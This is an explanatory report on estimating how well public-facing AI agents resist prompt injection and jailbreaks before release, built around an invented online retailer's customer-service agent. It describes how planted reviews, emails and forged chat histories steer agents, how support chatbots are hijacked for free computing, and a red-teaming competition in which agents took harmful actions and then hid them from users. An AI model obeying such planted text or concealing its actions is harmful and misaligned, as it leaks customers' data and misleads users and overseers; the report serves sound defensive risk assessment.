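# Estimating how well public-facing AI agents resist attack before release

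## What attack resistance means for a public-facing AI agent

A public-facing AI agent is a system that strangers can talk to and that can answer questions, look things up or take actions for an organisation. It is built on a language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict what text comes next. Most people who talk to the agent want help, but some want money or other people's data, and some just want to see what they can get it to write. Attack resistance is how rarely a stated kind of attacker, with stated access and effort, causes a stated harmful outcome. The organisation has to estimate it from tests before release, when nobody outside has yet attacked the agent.

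The example here is a retailer that sells household goods online. The retailer and all its figures are invented. Its customer-service agent answers questions about products and returns, looks up orders, issues small refunds, and reads customers' emails and product reviews.

### The parts of an agent

| Part | What it is | In the retailer's agent | Whose words can get in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The program that turns a text into the next piece of text | A model that the retailer rents from an AI company | The AI company's, through training |
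| System prompt | Standing instructions at the start of every text the model receives | Tone, returns rules, when to refund | The retailer's |
| Retrieved documents | Material that software fetches and adds to the text | Policy pages, reviews, emails | The retailer's, and those of anyone who posts a review or sends an email |
| Tools | Functions that the model can ask the software to run | Order lookup, email search, refund | Whatever customers once typed into the records, such as delivery notes |
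| Credentials | Keys that let the tools into other systems | Access to the order database and the payment system | Nobody's, but whoever steers the tools gets the use of the keys |
| Conversation memory | A record of earlier turns | The chat so far | The customer's and the agent's |

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) divides agents in much the same way. It adds that failures often cross from one part to another, so it helps to follow a single request through the whole agent.

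Suppose a signed-in customer tells a retailer's AI agent that her kettle arrived cracked, that she emailed a photo yesterday, and that she wants her money back. The software around the model combines the system prompt, a list of tools, the chat so far and her message into one text and passes it to the model. The model outputs a request to look up her order. The software runs the lookup with the retailer's credentials, adds the result to the text and runs the model again. On the next three runs, the model outputs requests for the returns policy, the email she sent, and a refund of the kettle's price, in that order. The payment system issues the refund, the software adds the confirmation to the text, and on the fifth run the model writes the reply that the customer sees. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines an agent as software that runs this kind of loop, repeatedly prompting a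 model, processing the output (for instance, by calling a function) and putting the result into the next prompt.

The model only produced text, and ordinary software acted on that text with the retailer's authority. The model never accessed the order database or the payment system itself. By the fourth run, the text included words from the retailer, the customer, a database and an inbox that anyone can write to.

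### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

A prompt injection is text that gets a model to depart from its operator's instructions. In a direct prompt injection, the person using the agent enters the attack into the conversation. For example, a customer might paste in a fake notice from head office that relaxes the refund rules.

In an indirect prompt injection, the attack is in material the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve it. Someone attacking the retailer could post a kettle review containing a passage meant for the agent. When another customer asks whether the kettle is any good, the software fetches the review and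 puts the passage in the same text as that customer's order details. NIST points out that in many indirect attacks the person harmed is the agent's own user. These attacks can also harm people outside the conversation. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* describes a malicious prompt that tricks a data-lookup agent into sending raw customer records instead of a summary.

Jailbreaking means trying to get around the restrictions on what a model will write, such as its refusal to give instructions for making a weapon. If it works on the retailer's agent, dangerous or abusive text appears under the retailer's name, though no money is transferred.

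Sources define "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" differently. NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of attack by the user through the prompt. The March 2026 page on prompt risks in *AI Insights*, a set of UK government guidance notes, distinguishes jailbreaking from prompt injection by goal. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* reserves "prompt injection" for instructions that a third party plants, so its definition excludes a customer who talks the agent into a refund. A retailer comparing suppliers' test results needs to ask which attacks each supplier included under these terms.

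### Why the model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an attack on databases that security staff will recognise. In SQL injection, the attacker types a fragment of a database command into a field on a web page, and a badly built site executes it. NIST calls the flaw behind prompt injection similar, since in both cases instructions and data travel in the same channel. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because SQL injection has a cure. In a parameterised query, the developer fixes the structure of the command before any customer input arrives, so the database can never interpret that input as a command. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that this cure does not carry over to prompt injection because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser separate code from data, and natural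 language has no such grammar. NIST and David C can both be right, since the two attacks share a cause but prompt injection lacks the remedy.

Developers label the parts of a model's input by source, such as the system prompt, the user or a tool's output. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes these labels as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how models represent the labels internally. They put different speakers' labels on identical web text and trained simple classifiers to recognise the label from the model's internal activity. They then applied the classifiers to a conversation about gardening in which every line was labelled as user text. The classifiers assigned passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability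 of being reasoning and a 2% probability of being user text, so style outweighed the label. This result came from one small open model, though the same pattern appeared in others. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers showed the least confusion about the speaker to 70% where they showed the most.

There is also a formal argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a preprint by independent researchers, consider an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of a piece of text and must say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both are equally likely, the best possible observer errs with probability

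P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sets of representations lie: 0 if they have the same distribution, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the observer would be wrong 5% of the time. For single words the overlap is obvious, since "refund" has the same initial representation whoever wrote it. For the later stages of processing, where the context has been mixed in, Pant and colleagues assume some overlap and do not prove it. The measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption plausible. A further step in the argument is that a finite amount of training cannot certify a model's behaviour over the endless ways of encoding the same content.

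The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't show how often attacks succeed, and that rate could differ enormously between two agents to which it applies equally. It also doesn't cover systems in which something beyond the model makes the decision. If the retailer's payment system rejects every refund above a fixed sum, no text in a chat or a review can get a larger refund approved.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has. He prefers to describe a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that people can manipulate it into using privileges they don't have themselves. Suppliers do not claim that a complete fix is possible. OpenAI wrote in a December 2025 post, quoted in Fortune (2025), that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

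### What a penetration test leaves out

Many organisations check a new website with a penetration test. Specialists attack the site for a week or two and list the flaws they find, the developers fix them, and the specialists try the same attacks again. This works because ordinary software mostly responds to the same input in the same way, so an attack that fails after the fix will keep failing. The retailer still needs such a test for its login page, its order database and the connections between its systems.

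A model normally picks each next word partly at random, so the same attack can fail on one run and succeed on another. If an attack succeeds in 2% of runs, a tester who tries it once has a 98% chance of recording a pass. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, from a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, gives this randomness as a reason to doubt that any fool-proof prevention exists. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) includes a real attack that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email disguised as office correspondence. It worked in 50% of tests with one particular user request. When a tester repeats an attack once after a repair and it fails, the repair may have worked or the attack may have failed by chance.

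Rewording an attack can make it much more effective. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports that ten classes of injection never got a secret out of GPT-4o, now an older model. When the same leak was presented as a routine technical requirement, the strongest wordings succeeded every time. Five of the six models in the study showed a similar gap. The paper cautions that average attack success rates depend on the wordings the testers chose, and the same is true of any test with a fixed list of attacks. Blocking the wordings that worked is a weak fix, and David C warns against such filters because an attacker can rephrase in infinitely many ways.

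The retailer also does not control how the model is repaired. *AI Insights* notes that models do not get the overnight patches that people expect of other software, and that tests and safeguards seldom carry over fully from one model version to the next. A clean test result in March may therefore be weak evidence of how well the model serving customers in June resists attack.

### Resistance, reliability and risk

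Attack resistance has to be expressed as a rate, because neither "secure" nor "insecure" describes a public-facing agent. The rate is meaningful only alongside the conditions that produced it. NIST warns that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that attackers with "more time, resourcing, or luck" could exploit. Testers can at least record the time and resources they used.

Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* describes a test in which the attacker controls the content of one email and has no prior knowledge of the user's conversation. Automated programs repeatedly refine the email based on the system's responses, to make the agent send private information from the conversation, such as a passport number, to the attacker's address. Google then measures how often the finished emails succeed across many conversations. It makes the attacks as strong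 as it can because weak ones reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

Each combination of entry point, attacker and harmful outcome is a scenario that needs its own estimate. For the retailer, one scenario is a signed-in customer who spends an evening in the chat trying to get a refund on an order that does not qualify. Another is a stranger who plants a review to obtain another customer's address. The agent may resist the first attack well and the second badly, in which case an average would be inaccurate for both.

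Reliability, meaning how well the agent serves people who are not attacking it, is a different property from attack resistance. NIST distinguishes average-case from worst-case performance and notes that systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse under attack. Suppose an odd phrase makes the retailer's agent pay out wrongly, and it comes up in one honest conversation in a million. A customer satisfaction survey will not detect the fault, but an attacker who finds the phrase can use it in every conversation. Syed and colleagues likewise note that published benchmarks of what agents can do do not by themselves measure resistance to attack. High resistance does not prove reliability either. An agent that refuses every refund resists refund fraud perfectly but fails customers with valid claims, such as the woman with the cracked kettle.

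The expected yearly loss from attacks on an agent is roughly the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the loss from each success. Tests before release measure only the share that succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that in OWASP's list of August 2026, practitioners ranked prompt injection first among the risks to language-model applications for the third year running, although it would have missed the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams defend hard against injection, so fewer clean exploits reach the public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few attackers had tried yet. The retailer cannot infer its own agent's resistance from either the ranking or the count.

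The knowledge needed for an estimate is scattered across the company. The business owner knows what a wrongly paid refund costs and how much delay honest customers will tolerate, but probably not whether the order-lookup key gives access to one customer's record or everyone's. IT knows that, as well as which model version is running and what the logs keep, but may never have heard about the refund fraud that the returns desk sees every January. Security knows how attackers work and how much effort a given prize is likely to attract, but often has not read the refund rules. *AI Insights* also counts legal teams, compliance officers and leadership among those responsible. The retailer's lawyers have a direct interest in the review scenario, where another customer's personal data is at stake.

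## Risk assessment: what an attacker could reach and how much resistance is needed

A risk assessment collects this knowledge before anyone runs an attack test. The business owner, IT and security write down what an attacker could reach through the agent, and by which route. They then work out how often each kind of attack can succeed before losses exceed what the business accepts. Without that limit, the retailer could measure an attack success rate (ASR, the share of attempts that succeed) of 0.5% and not know whether it was low enough.

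### Entry points, assets and actions

The inventory begins as three lists: entry points, assets and actions. Entry points are the places where an outsider's words can enter the model's input. Assets are the things an attacker might want. Actions are everything the agent and the software around it can do, including things nobody thinks of as risky.

At its first meeting, the retailer makes three short lists. The entry points are the chat window, customers' emails, product reviews and, at the suggestion of someone from IT, the delivery notes that customers type at checkout. The assets are refund money and customer records. The agent's actions are order lookup, email search and refunds.

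The retailer chose to have its agent read reviews, but other shops may not know whether theirs does. In *When AI Meets the Web*, Kaya, Landerer and colleagues (2025) studied 17 chatbot plugins, ready-made add-ons that mostly small businesses install on their websites. Fifteen came with tools that copy a site's pages into the chatbot's reference material without separating the shop's own text from its customers' comments. The researchers then randomly sampled 100 online shops that used the most popular plugin. Thirty-six displayed reviews or comments on their product pages, and at 13 of those the chatbot answered a question about a customer's complaint with details from the reviews. The researchers think the true share is higher, because they asked each chatbot at most five questions and some chatbots refused to discuss individual customers.

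When listing assets, it helps to compare what each credential opens with what the agent needs. *AI Security*, a page by the German security consultancy SRLabs, includes an illustrative table with one column for the access an assistant needs and another for the access it has. An assistant that has to read one support ticket may hold a key to every ticket in the company. When the retailer's IT staff fill in the same columns, they find that the order-lookup key opens every customer's record, although the agent only needs the orders of the person in the chat, so they list the whole customer database as the asset.

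### What the first lists leave out

Many chat windows offer to email the customer a copy of the conversation. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes how attackers can use this function to send phishing emails, which impersonate a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the bug-bounty company Intigriti, found a chatbot that would write such an email and send it to a stranger from the company's own support address, so the recipient would have little reason to doubt it. According to the article, most security teams would classify an emailed transcript as "informative" and take no further action. The retailer's IT staff check their chat software and find that the function was on by default.

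The same research found more gaps of this kind. Some agents that answer email treated the visible sender as proof of identity, so an impostor could get information about someone else's account. A limit on verification-code guesses in chat may not apply by phone, even though both give access to the same account. A support inbox also receives password-reset codes for the company's own accounts on other services, such as social media, and an agent that reads the inbox can pass those codes on. Human approval can fail too. In one example, an attacker's email included a fake earlier approval from support staff, and the support software displayed it as genuine, which led to a $4,200 refund.

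Companies evidently took the findings seriously, paying more than 50,000 dollars in bounties for them. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire do not say how many agents withstood the same attacks, so their cases are a good source of scenarios but don't show how often attacks succeed.

Computing time is another asset that a first list tends to miss. Companies that rent a model usually pay by the token (a word or piece of a word), so a visitor who gets a shop's agent to write computer code is spending the shop's money. Some of the famous stories about this are doubtful. Fast Company's *No, McDonald's AI bot didn't go rogue* reports, from an unnamed source, that an internal investigation found no evidence for a viral claim about McDonald's. CIO's *AI token freeloaders are coming for your customer support chatbot* (2026) reports that Chipotle called a picture of its ordering bot writing code "Photoshopped"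 and said that the bot does not use generative AI. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* conflicts with that denial. It describes a developer who connected the same bot to a coding program, and says that Chipotle then changed its software to prevent a repeat. The evidence about Amazon's bot is stronger, since CIO's own journalists reproduced the behavior.

The cost of people using a support agent for programming depends on who is doing it. One of CIO's experts estimates that an ordinary support question takes 200 to 300 tokens and a programming request more than 2,000, roughly ten times as much. If 5% of chats were programming requests, they would make up about a third of the token bill, but the 5% is the experts' guess and nobody has measured it. If the retailer had a million chats a year, and an ordinary chat cost one cent and a programming request ten, the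 50,000 programming requests would cost it 5,000 euros. In that case, the Gartner analyst who told CIO that this was unlikely to "break the bank" would be right.

Resellers could make misuse of a chatbot far more expensive for the company that runs it. Hackaday's *Cheap AI Token Resellers* (2026) describes businesses that gather AI access from free trials, stolen cards and badly built support chatbots, and resell it at a tenth of the usual price. Their software sends requests around the clock. In *Váš firemní chatbot může pracovat pro hackery* (Czech for "your company chatbot can work for hackers"), Brejlová reports a demonstration in Prague by Chema Alonso, a vice-president at the internet company Cloudflare. A comics shop's chatbot refused to write code, then agreed when Alonso rephrased the request. He then showed how to turn the chatbot into a service that other people could use for their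 own tasks at the shop's expense.

An agent can also do damage just by answering. Fast Company describes how a visitor got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a 76,000-dollar car for one dollar. Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund rule with no attacker involved, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for what its website told the customer. The retailer adds "making a promise" to its list of actions, although it requires no tool.

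### Ordinary software around the model

An attacker can cause some of the worst outcomes without clever wording. In eight of the plugins that Kaya and colleagues studied, which ran on about 8,000 sites, the visitor's browser sent the whole conversation history with each new message, and the server accepted it without checking it. A visitor could therefore change the record of what the chatbot had said earlier. In seven of the eight, a visitor could also add messages with the authority of the system prompt. On 300 live sites, asking for the system prompt worked 1% of the time, while forging messages worked on 73% of the sites. Testers who only typed attacks into the chat window would have missed this flaw, so the list of entry points needs a separate item for the server.

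The consultancy Pen Test Partners reported a similar weakness in the chatbot of the train company Eurostar. SiliconANGLE (2025) notes that the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, and that the consultants expected the flaws to matter more if Eurostar later added bookings or account access. mldangelo, who works on the open-source attack-testing tool Promptfoo, objects that most of the findings were not vulnerabilities, because nobody crossed a security boundary or showed any real harm. The objection is fair for the chatbot as it was tested. Assessors should therefore tie every scenario to a harmful outcome, and go through the inventory again whenever the agent gets a new tool or data source.

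Deutsche Telekom's *The chatbot as exploit* describes a flaw in Rasa, a product for building chatbots. The company's testers could run their own code on the server and take it over completely by replacing the bot's model files over a remote interface. According to the US government's vulnerability database (NVD, *CVE-2024-49375 Detail*), that interface is off by default, so a company's exposure depended on a setting that the business owner had probably never heard of. Rasa has since fixed the flaw.

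In *We don't need to hack your AI Agent*, Rehme, Piontek and Marx of SRLabs report an even shorter route into a large company's public assistant, one that didn't require attacking the model. Someone had left the server in debugging mode, so it answered a faulty request with a detailed error page that included an administrator's name and password. With those, the researchers could read every conversation and change the assistant's settings. They also found live identity tokens belonging to staff, one of which gave access to the profiles of millions of employee accounts. SRLabs describes this as "One case, not a population" and says that a study of how common such openings are has yet to be done.

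SRLabs tests in a fixed order because of experiences like these. It starts with what is reachable from outside and what the assistant's identity permits, then tests the surrounding application, and finally the model. The retailer can do the same and give the early stages to its existing penetration testers. The scenarios still belong in the inventory, because otherwise the AI team and the web team may each assume that the other has covered the chatbot's admin page.

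### OWASP and NIST as checklists

Published lists can help a team find risks it has overlooked. OWASP (2026) released its current top ten for language-model applications in August. SC Media reports that prompt injection ranks first, disclosure of sensitive information second and excessive agency third. Risks from suppliers are fourth, ahead of poisoning of data or models, unbounded consumption, misinformation and hidden context exposure. The last two are weaknesses in embeddings, the numerical form in which many agents store documents for searching, and careless handling of the model's output.

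Beside each of the ten risks, the retailer writes either a scenario or a reason why it does not apply. "Unbounded consumption" covers the resellers, and "misinformation" covers the invented refund rule. "Hidden context exposure" includes leaks of the system prompt, and given the 73% that Kaya and colleagues recorded, it would be unwise to keep a discount code or a password there. "Excessive agency" means that an agent has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires, which is the problem with the order-lookup key. In the announcement from OWASP (2026), Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity calls this the risk on which expert opinion and the incident record agree most clearly. His company sells protection for agents, but the order-lookup key is reason enough for the retailer to take the risk seriously.

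OWASP's separate list for agentic applications, from December 2025, covers systems that plan and act. Its entries include tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, memory poisoning, and attacks that exploit people's trust in an agent. The forged refund approval fits the last entry. The debugging page that a developer left open is an ordinary misconfiguration, which OWASP's older list for web applications covers.

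NIST's guidance is broader. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) sorts the work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. The inventory belongs to "map", where an organisation records the system's purpose, its third-party components, and the likelihood and size of each possible impact, drawing partly on past incidents. A companion profile for generative AI (2024) names twelve risks, several of which arise without any attacker. Lawyers and business owners may find the profile an easier starting point than OWASP's list, which engineers wrote largely for engineers.

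Neither OWASP nor NIST can supply the retailer's numbers. OWASP's ranking is an average over a whole industry, and a shop that issues refunds has different priorities from a hospital. NIST's framework explicitly leaves each organisation using it to decide how much risk is tolerable.

### Combining the lists into scenarios

Seven entry points, three kinds of attacker and eight harmful outcomes make 168 combinations, most of them impossible or pointless. To rule these out, IT traces whether text from the entry point can reach the model while it has the means to cause the outcome. For data theft, SRLabs requires that the agent has access to private data, that untrusted content reaches the model, and that there is a way to send data out. A planted review meets all three conditions if the model receives it in the same text as a customer's order details and the agent can send email. Refund fraud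 requires only a refund tool and a customer who persuades the agent to use it.

The retailer keeps these scenarios:

| Entry point | Attacker | Harmful outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Signed-in customer | Refund on an order that does not qualify |
| Chat, email or review | Criminal group | Disclosure of customer records |
| Product review | Stranger | Another customer's address reaches the attacker |
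| Email | Impostor | Account data goes to the wrong person |
| Transcript function | Stranger | Phishing from the retailer's support address |
| Support inbox | Stranger | Theft of a reset code for one of the retailer's own accounts |
| Email to staff | Dishonest customer | Refund on the strength of a forged approval |
| Chat, or the server behind it | Reseller | Computing at the retailer's expense |
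| Chat | Prankster | Embarrassing promise or dangerous advice |
| Admin and debugging pages | Stranger | Control of the whole agent |

Each row needs a named owner who can estimate what the outcome would cost. Rows without an owner tend to go without an estimate, and the second half of the assessment can't start until the estimates are done.

### From tolerable loss to required resistance

With N attempts in a year, a share p of them successful and a loss of c from each success, the expected yearly loss is N × p × c. If the business will tolerate a yearly loss of T, then p has to satisfy

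p ≤ T / (N × c)

The retailer expects 20,000 dishonest refund attempts a year. A wrongly paid refund costs 40 euros on average, so the retailer would lose 800,000 euros if every attempt succeeded. The business owner will tolerate losses of 8,000 euros a year, so at most 1% of attempts, or 200 a year, may succeed.

For customer records, the retailer counts campaigns instead of single attempts, because someone who wants a whole database will not give up after one refusal. A campaign is everything one attacker tries in pursuit of one goal. The retailer expects 200 campaigns a year. A successful one would cost 500,000 euros in investigation, letters to customers, legal claims and lost trade, and the retailer will tolerate an expected loss of 10,000 euros a year. At most 10,000 / (200 × 500,000) = 0.01% of campaigns, or one in 10,000, can therefore succeed. Since a campaign may contain many attempts,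 the limit for a single attempt is lower still.

Records require a hundred times as much resistance as refunds, although the tolerable losses for the two are nearly the same. If most tests were refund attempts, an average attack success rate of 0.8% across both scenarios might look like a pass even though the result on records was disastrous.

For some scenarios the formula gives 100% or more, which means the retailer could afford to let every attempt succeed. This is true of the 50,000 programming requests if the retailer tolerates a loss of 5,000 euros from them. In that case, it does not need to spend any of its testing budget on these requests.

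The loss per success should exclude whatever the retailer can recover, but include the cost of the staff time spent recovering it. For refunds, a reasonable starting point for the tolerable loss is the amount of fraud that human staff already let through, because an agent that did no worse would leave the company no poorer. Someone should also check the total across all scenarios before approving the individual tolerances. Ten scenarios with a tolerance of 10,000 euros a year each would mean accepting an expected loss of 100,000 euros a year.

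Planted attacks are easy to miscount. Invicti, which makes security scanners, points out that an injection in an agent's memory or document store affects every later conversation that draws on it. So one poisoned review could reach hundreds of customers. If the retailer counts the review as one attempt, the loss per success has to include the harm to every customer affected before somebody removes it.

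### When the attack frequencies are guesses

Nobody knows N, so a precise threshold rests on a guess and can look more scientific than it is. The returns staff can count the frauds they caught last January, but not the ones they missed, and they have never dealt with an attacker who can hold a thousand conversations at once. Published incidents don't help much, for the same reasons that OWASP's own incident count is hard to interpret.

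One option is to vary the guess at the number of attacks and see whether the decision changes. The threshold is inversely proportional to that number, so a guess that is ten times too high makes the threshold ten times too low.

| Scenario | A tenth of the estimate | The estimate | Ten times the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds, per attempt | 2,000 attempts: 10% | 20,000 attempts: 1% | 200,000 attempts: 0.1% |
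| Customer records, per campaign | 20 campaigns: 0.1% | 200 campaigns: 0.01% | 2,000 campaigns: 0.001% |
| Programming requests, per attempt | 5,000 attempts: no limit | 50,000 attempts: 100% | 500,000 attempts: 10% |

For refunds, whether an agent passes can depend on the guessed number of attempts. An agent with an ASR of 0.5% would pass at 20,000 attempts but fail at 200,000, where the expected loss would be 40,000 euros. The guess doesn't matter for an agent with an ASR of 0.05%, which passes in all three columns, or for one with 15%, which fails in all three.

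The retailer can then rearrange the formula to find how many attempts it could withstand at 0.5%. The answer is 8,000 / (0.005 × 40), or 40,000 a year, about 110 a day. The returns desk can judge whether 110 dishonest claims a day is plausible much more easily than it can estimate a number from scratch. The retailer can also afford to check its guess after release, since each mistake costs 40 euros and the count of suspicious claims will show early on whether the guess was badly wrong.

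For customer records, a tenfold error in the estimated number of campaigns, in either direction, doesn't change the decision. Even at 20 campaigns a year the limit is 0.1%, and showing a rate that low takes thousands of test campaigns without a success. The limit would rise to 2% only if the retailer faced one campaign a year, 200 times fewer than it estimated. Nor can the retailer release the agent and learn from experience, because the first successful attack would cost 500,000 euros. In all three columns, the sensible course is to reduce what the agent can reach and stop relying on the model to refuse.

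The assessment changes most abruptly for programming requests. At the original estimate they need no attention, but a reseller sending ten million requests a year would cost the retailer a million euros if they all succeeded, and the limit would fall to 0.5%. The retailer does not have to predict whether a reseller will turn up, because a spending cap costs little and works however many requests arrive.

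A harder problem is that N depends on p, because attackers go where attacks work. The coding-program developer in Gizmodo's story also published step-by-step instructions for doing the same to other companies' chatbots, naming Lowe's, Home Depot, Sephora and Expedia. Once such a guide exists, attempts can rise far more than tenfold in a few days, and everyone who follows it will be using the method that succeeds. The link between N and p can also help the retailer. Hackaday notes that resellers depend on free or nearly free access, so anything that raises their costs encourages them to look for an easier target. Because the formula treats N as fixed, it is too lenient for an agent with an easily copied weakness and probably too strict for one that wastes attackers' time.

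### When expected loss is the wrong measure

The formula treats a guaranteed loss of 10,000 euros every year as equal to a 2% yearly chance of losing 500,000 euros. The two may well be equal for a large chain. A company with less than 500,000 euros in reserve would survive the smaller losses indefinitely, but a single successful campaign could bankrupt it. At the threshold of a 0.01% success rate per campaign, 200 campaigns a year give about a 2% chance of at least one success, rising to nearly 10% over five years.

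Such a company should limit the chance of the event itself. If q is the highest yearly probability of ruin that the owners will accept, it is enough that

p ≤ q / N

This limit is safe even if attackers copy from one another, because the chance that at least one campaign succeeds is never more than the sum of their separate chances. With q at 0.1% and 200 campaigns a year, p can be at most 0.0005%, or one campaign in 200,000. That is a twentieth of the limit from expected loss.

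Many small losses can also happen at once. If a working refund trick spread on social media and 5,000 people used it over a weekend, the retailer would lose 200,000 euros, 25 times what it tolerates in a year, even if the average ASR had been well under 1% until then. For refunds, the retailer therefore needs a limit on losses before somebody notices, in addition to the threshold.

Legal breaches don't fit the formula well either. A regulator investigating a leak will ask whether the company took reasonable precautions. If narrowing one database key would have prevented the leak, having budgeted for 0.02 leaks a year is a poor defense. The lawyers may therefore mark some outcomes as unacceptable, and the company then has to take every reasonable measure against them, however low the expected loss.

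The 500,000 euros cover what a leak would cost the retailer. They do not include the harm to a customer whose violent former partner learns her new address, except to the extent that she sues. Fast Company reports that researchers got Amazon's shopping assistant to list places to acquire dangerous chemicals, and any resulting harm would fall on people who never used the shop. A business owner can accept a loss of refund money on the company's behalf, but it is much less clear that he can ethically accept risks like these on behalf of strangers.

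## What published tests show about the underlying models

The retailer rents its model and has many to choose from. Running a full attack test of its own agent on each one would cost too much, but the retailer can use published tests to narrow the list to two or three. These tests run the same attacks on many models, which few buyers could afford to do themselves. The tested agents have different tools and instructions from the retailer's, so the results are more useful for ruling out models than for predicting losses.

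### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week public competition, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena. The security company Gray Swan ran it with several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic proposed the competition, but participants saw the models only under random names, so they could not deliberately go easier on a model they favoured.

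Each scenario gives the agent an ordinary task and one place where it encounters the attacker's text, such as an email, a code comment or part of a web page. One scenario closely resembles the retailer's review problem. A user asks a shopping assistant to post a five-star review, and the attack is in the comment field of an existing review. The attacker wins if the assistant posts one star and tells the user that it posted five.

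Most scenarios have two such conditions. A program checks whether the agent took the harmful action, and a language model judges whether the agent's final reply hid it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and also hid it in roughly half of those, which gives the 8.5%. More robust models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, took the harmful action in 1% to 3% of attempts. If the retailer's agent emails a customer's address to a stranger, the retailer has a data leak whether or not the agent mentions it afterwards, so the relevant figure for that scenario is the higher one, which counts all harmful actions.

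The attackers also knew more than real attackers would. They could read the whole conversation before writing their attack, and they knew which action they had to trigger. Someone who plants a kettle review does not know what the next customer will ask or what the retailer's tools are called. The organisers also asked developers to switch off any filters they normally run around their models. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on an agent's vulnerability within a single turn. The attackers' extra knowledge supports that description, but the requirement to stay hidden lowers the rates.

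Text-based agents that use tools, like the retailer's, were the easiest to attack. Attacks on them succeeded 4.8% of the time, compared with 3.1% for agents that operate a screen and 2.5% for coding agents. A buyer should look for results in the setting closest to its own, because an overall figure can hide large differences between settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate, for example, was 16.2% in the screen scenarios and 8.9% in the tool scenarios.

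### Half a percent of attempts, a third of scenarios

Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, but participants broke it at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios. Each scenario received more than 300 attempts on average, so even a low success rate could still produce at least one success in many of them. The results exclude four other scenarios from a pilot round.

All the successes came in 13 of the 37 scenarios. A rate of 0.5% comes to about 60 successes, which would have been spread over about 30 scenarios if they had fallen at random. If every scenario received the same number of attempts, the success rate was about 1.4% in those 13 and zero in the other 24. Participants chose their own targets, so that split is only approximate, but it shows that the average is a poor forecast for any one scenario. A retailer considering this model would need to know which group its own review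 scenario resembles.

For every model, successful attacks also increased roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that attackers were running out of ideas. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the 37 scenarios.

### Attacks that transfer from one model to another

After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 attacks in this set that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack strong enough to overcome thorough safety training exploits something basic in how models follow instructions, while simpler attacks also work on weaker models.

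Some attacks needed hardly any adjustment to work against different targets. One participant wrote 63 versions of a text that presents the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel. With minimal changes of wording, the text worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. An attacker may not have to study the retailer's agent first, since a text that worked elsewhere may work there too.

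Gray Swan has published the test environment and 95 attacks, all of which succeeded against Qwen and failed against every closed model in the study. If the retailer ran those attacks on one of the same closed models, it would almost certainly see every attack fail, because the researchers had chosen attacks that failed there. The full collection is more informative, and Gray Swan offers to test models against it on request.

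### Capability and age

Dziemian and colleagues did not find clear evidence that more capable models are harder to attack. Across 13 models, they found a correlation of −0.31 between attack success and scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. A correlation of −1 would mean that attack success falls in a straight line as scores rise, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. With so few models, a correlation of this size could easily be chance (p = 0.3). Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both score around 85% on the science questions, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 4.8% against Kimi K2.

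Within one developer's range, capability may be a better guide. The rate was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% for the smaller Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% for Haiku 4.5, the smallest. Across developers, how a company trains its models appears to matter more. Results from the earlier Agent Red Teaming competition (Zou et al., 2025) suggested the same. Many of the same researchers ran that competition, but it tested only tool-using agents and didn't require attacks to stay hidden.

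The Agent Red Teaming benchmark is now of little use for comparing good models. Anthropic writes in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that it stopped reporting the benchmark because Claude models had scored at or near the best possible result for several releases. A supplier that still advertises a near-perfect score on it has not shown that its model resists attack better than other good models.

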